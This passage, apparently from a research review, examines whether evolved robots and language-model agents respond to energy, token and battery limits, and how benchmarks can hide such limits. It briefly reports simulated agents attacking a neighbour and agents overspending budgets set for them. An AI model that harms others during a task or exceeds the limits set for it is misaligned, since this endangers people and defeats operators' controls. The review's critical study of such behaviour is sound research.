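Over five runs of each kind, the two groups caught balls about equally well, but the robots without the penalty used nearly twice as much energy. The best of these spun rapidly while spiralling outwards until they ran into a ball. They seemed not to be using their sensors, so McHale and Husbands evolved more robots without the penalty, this time with the sensors switched off. These scored 0.849, against 0.842 with sensors, so sensing did not improve the score when there was no energy penalty.

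A second experiment used 18 balls and added a reflex that stopped the robot from turning when it detected one.

| Energy penalty | Sensors | Average score | Score per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.77 | 1.33 |
| Yes | No | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.89 | 6.03 |

The blind robots did worse once they were penalised for using energy, as we would expect if they had been using effort to make up for their lack of sight. The high score in the last row is harder to interpret because the experiment didn't test robots that had sensors and faced no penalty. The new reflex might have helped those robots just as much. The first experiment did test them, but it didn't test blind robots with a penalty. Together, the two experiments cover all four combinations, though in different worlds.

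The experimenters also chose the constants 600 and 150 by hand, and $E$ counted only the energy used to move things. It left out the energy used for sensing and computing, which favours robots that look before they move. The robots also could not sense their own energy use. The penalty can therefore explain why evolution produced robots that used little energy, but a robot from this experiment would not use less when its battery was low.

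### Language models with a budget or a battery

A language-model agent usually learns about its limits from words in its prompt. A robot vacuum cleaner similarly responds to its battery gauge rather than directly to its battery, so this is not a fault in itself. But the agent's behaviour should change when the number in the prompt changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant words change. Most of the agents tested in 2025 and 2026 fell short of this. Their behaviour usually followed the description of the limit, if it followed anything, and did so unreliably unless training had attached consequences to that description.

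In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a limit separately from the effect of telling the agent about it. Their agents tried to repair short faulty programs and learned after each attempt only how many tests the program passed. A cap of 1,532 tokens allowed about two attempts. The researchers varied whether the software enforced the cap and whether the prompt stated it. They also tested a placebo, an irrelevant sentence about as long as the statement of the cap. Each row of the table covers 544 runs.

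| Cap enforced | Sentence added to the prompt | Programs repaired | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No | States the budget | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 630 |
| Yes | Irrelevant | 60.7% | 602 |
| Yes | States the budget | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the cap lowered performance by 20 percentage points. Telling the agents about the cap appeared to recover 4.4 of those points, but the irrelevant sentence recovered 7.2, so the information about the budget was not what helped. Agents told of an unenforced budget of 1,532 tokens used six times that many. The cap therefore explains the agents' results, because it cut them off, but it doesn't explain their choices.

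However, the experiment is a weak test of planning. An agent with two attempts and almost no feedback has little to plan, so a perfect planner might have behaved much like these agents. The agents also ran on small open models, and stronger models might have made more use of the announcement.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, raised the search budget of a web-search agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent made 13.8 searches per question with a budget of 30 and 14.2 with a budget of 100. The researchers take this as a sign that it was unaware of its budget. The similar counts could also mean that the agent seldom needed even 30 searches, but it answered only about one question in ten correctly, so it had good reason to keep looking.

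Agents performed better when they saw their remaining budget after each step. On 500 software tasks with 50 tool calls each, a coding agent solved 55.4 per cent with the display and 36.8 per cent without it, using almost the same number of calls. But the display came with instructions. Search agents, for instance, were told to send three to five queries at once while at least 70 per cent of the budget remained, and only one when less than 30 per cent did. The agents may therefore have been following a designer's rule, like the robot that turns at 20 per cent. There was also no placebo, but the content of the display probably had some effect, because the gain of 18.6 points is much larger than the gain from Nabi and colleagues' irrelevant sentence.

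Training can make agents take account of a stated budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that agents often overspend a budget that appears only in the prompt. After training that penalised overspending, a single model adapted its use of resources to the budget, including budgets not used in training. Its adaptation to new budgets is good evidence that it had not just memorised a habit. Similarly, Schneider and colleagues' small model coped with time pressure only after training in games that kept running while it decided what to do.

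General ability does not seem to be enough to make an agent aware of its budget. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to estimate, at each step of a task, upper and lower bounds on their remaining budget, and to raise an alert if they were unlikely to finish. Across four environments, the correlation between ability and budget awareness was about 0.35, so differences in ability account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in awareness.

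There is less evidence on how agents respond to a low battery. *AgentSpec* (2026) describes a simulated delivery agent whose scooter was down to 12 per cent charge, with 310 metres of range left and a charging station 46 metres away. The prompt did not tell it to charge, but a memory of an earlier flat battery led it to do so before it accepted another order. Charging was sensible, but this is a single case. To find out whether the low charge or the memory was responsible, the experimenters could give the agent the same memory with a nearly full battery. If it still went to charge, it would be following a habit rather than responding to the battery level.

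In Lima, Vinci and colleagues' *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026), a language model directed an agricultural robot by choosing one action at a time. When a simulated battery ran low, the model broke off the mission and docked the robot to charge, but only after the current action finished. The delay probably comes from the control software, which has the model check for events between actions. If the battery ran low during a long drive, such a robot could have too little charge left to reach its dock by the time the model checked.

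Wording can change an agent's behaviour while its energy stays the same. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour much less often when Masumori and Ikegami called their simulation a game. But with about six trials per condition, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials with either wording. They did not repeat the test with better-fed agents, so we can't tell how much of the aggression was due to hunger. The format of the prompt had a more consistent effect. In tests with one agent, every model gathered two to three times as much energy when the prompt listed the coordinates of nearby food as when it showed the same surroundings as a map of text characters.

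Liu, Li and colleagues found that presentation had an even larger effect. GPT-4.1 switched correctly in 44 of 48 pairs when it had only a text map of the form, but in none when it also had the picture, although it had the same number of reads left in both cases.

### What spoils a test, and what to report

A test can fail because it omits the limit it is meant to study. Each common omission leaves signs that readers can look for.

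| What the test leaves out | How the omission shows |
|---|---|
| Energy for sensing and computing | Adding a sensor or a larger model never lowers the score |
| Lasting consequences of failure | Agents do well over many short episodes but seldom survive one long run |
| Human help | The robot's logged actions don't account for all the progress, or objects move between them |
| Time spent thinking | The score stays the same however slowly the model replies |

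Resetting the agent and ignoring the energy used by computing matter most for energy limits, since an agent that always restarts with a full battery has no reason to save energy. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gathers other researchers' results on the omissions that matter for timing. In RT-Safe, a simulated test of city navigation, collisions on the hardest routes rose more than twelvefold when the world kept running while the models deliberated. The share of completed tasks hardly changed, but the share completed safely fell from 19.8 to 0.7 per cent, so recording only completion would have hidden the effect of the deadline.

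Giving agents extra time or information can also hide a limit. One robot system succeeded in 47.1 per cent of its trials on a benchmark called RoboDojo, but 97 of its 99 successes came after the benchmark's own step limit. Under that limit, its success rate was 1 per cent. In another experiment, agents could tell from their tools' replies when they had succeeded. When the experimenters removed this information, the agents had to judge for themselves when to stop, and the average scores of two systems fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and from 42.0 to 26.1.

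*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes nine principles to prevent such confusion, several of which apply to tests of limits. Researchers should hold the surrounding software fixed when they compare models, and hold the model fixed when they compare software. Someone other than the agent should verify success, using information that the agent cannot reach. Tests on real robots should report every reset and all human assistance.

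Tests should also run on the world's clock and report the age of the observations behind each action:

$$\Delta t_{\text{obs}} = t_{\text{effect}} - t_{\text{capture}}.$$

The age of the observation that an action is based on can differ a good deal from the time the model takes to reply. The robot in Chen's example stops to plan after every eight movements. The first movement in each chunk of eight is based on an image 0.15 seconds old, and the last on an image 0.5 seconds old.

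Another proposal is to report the chance that all $k$ trials succeed, as well as the average success rate. The first figure is often more important for an agent that has to keep itself running. A robot that docks successfully 90 per cent of the time has only a 35 per cent chance of docking ten times in a row, and one failure may leave it with a flat battery.

The proposals come together in a "harness card" to accompany every result. It records:

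- the model, its version and its reasoning budget
- the surrounding software, including prompts, skills, memory and checks
- the robot's body and the commands that the model can give it
- what the model can observe, including anything a real robot could not know
- whether the world pauses while the model thinks
- the number of runs, with confidence intervals
- how often people or fixed rules intervened, and how a person can take over.

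The card would show whether the world was paused or a bystander helped, but it has no entry for energy. To test whether a battery explains a robot's behaviour, researchers would also have to report the measured power used for moving, sensing and computing, the battery's charge at the start of each run, and what happened when the battery ran out.
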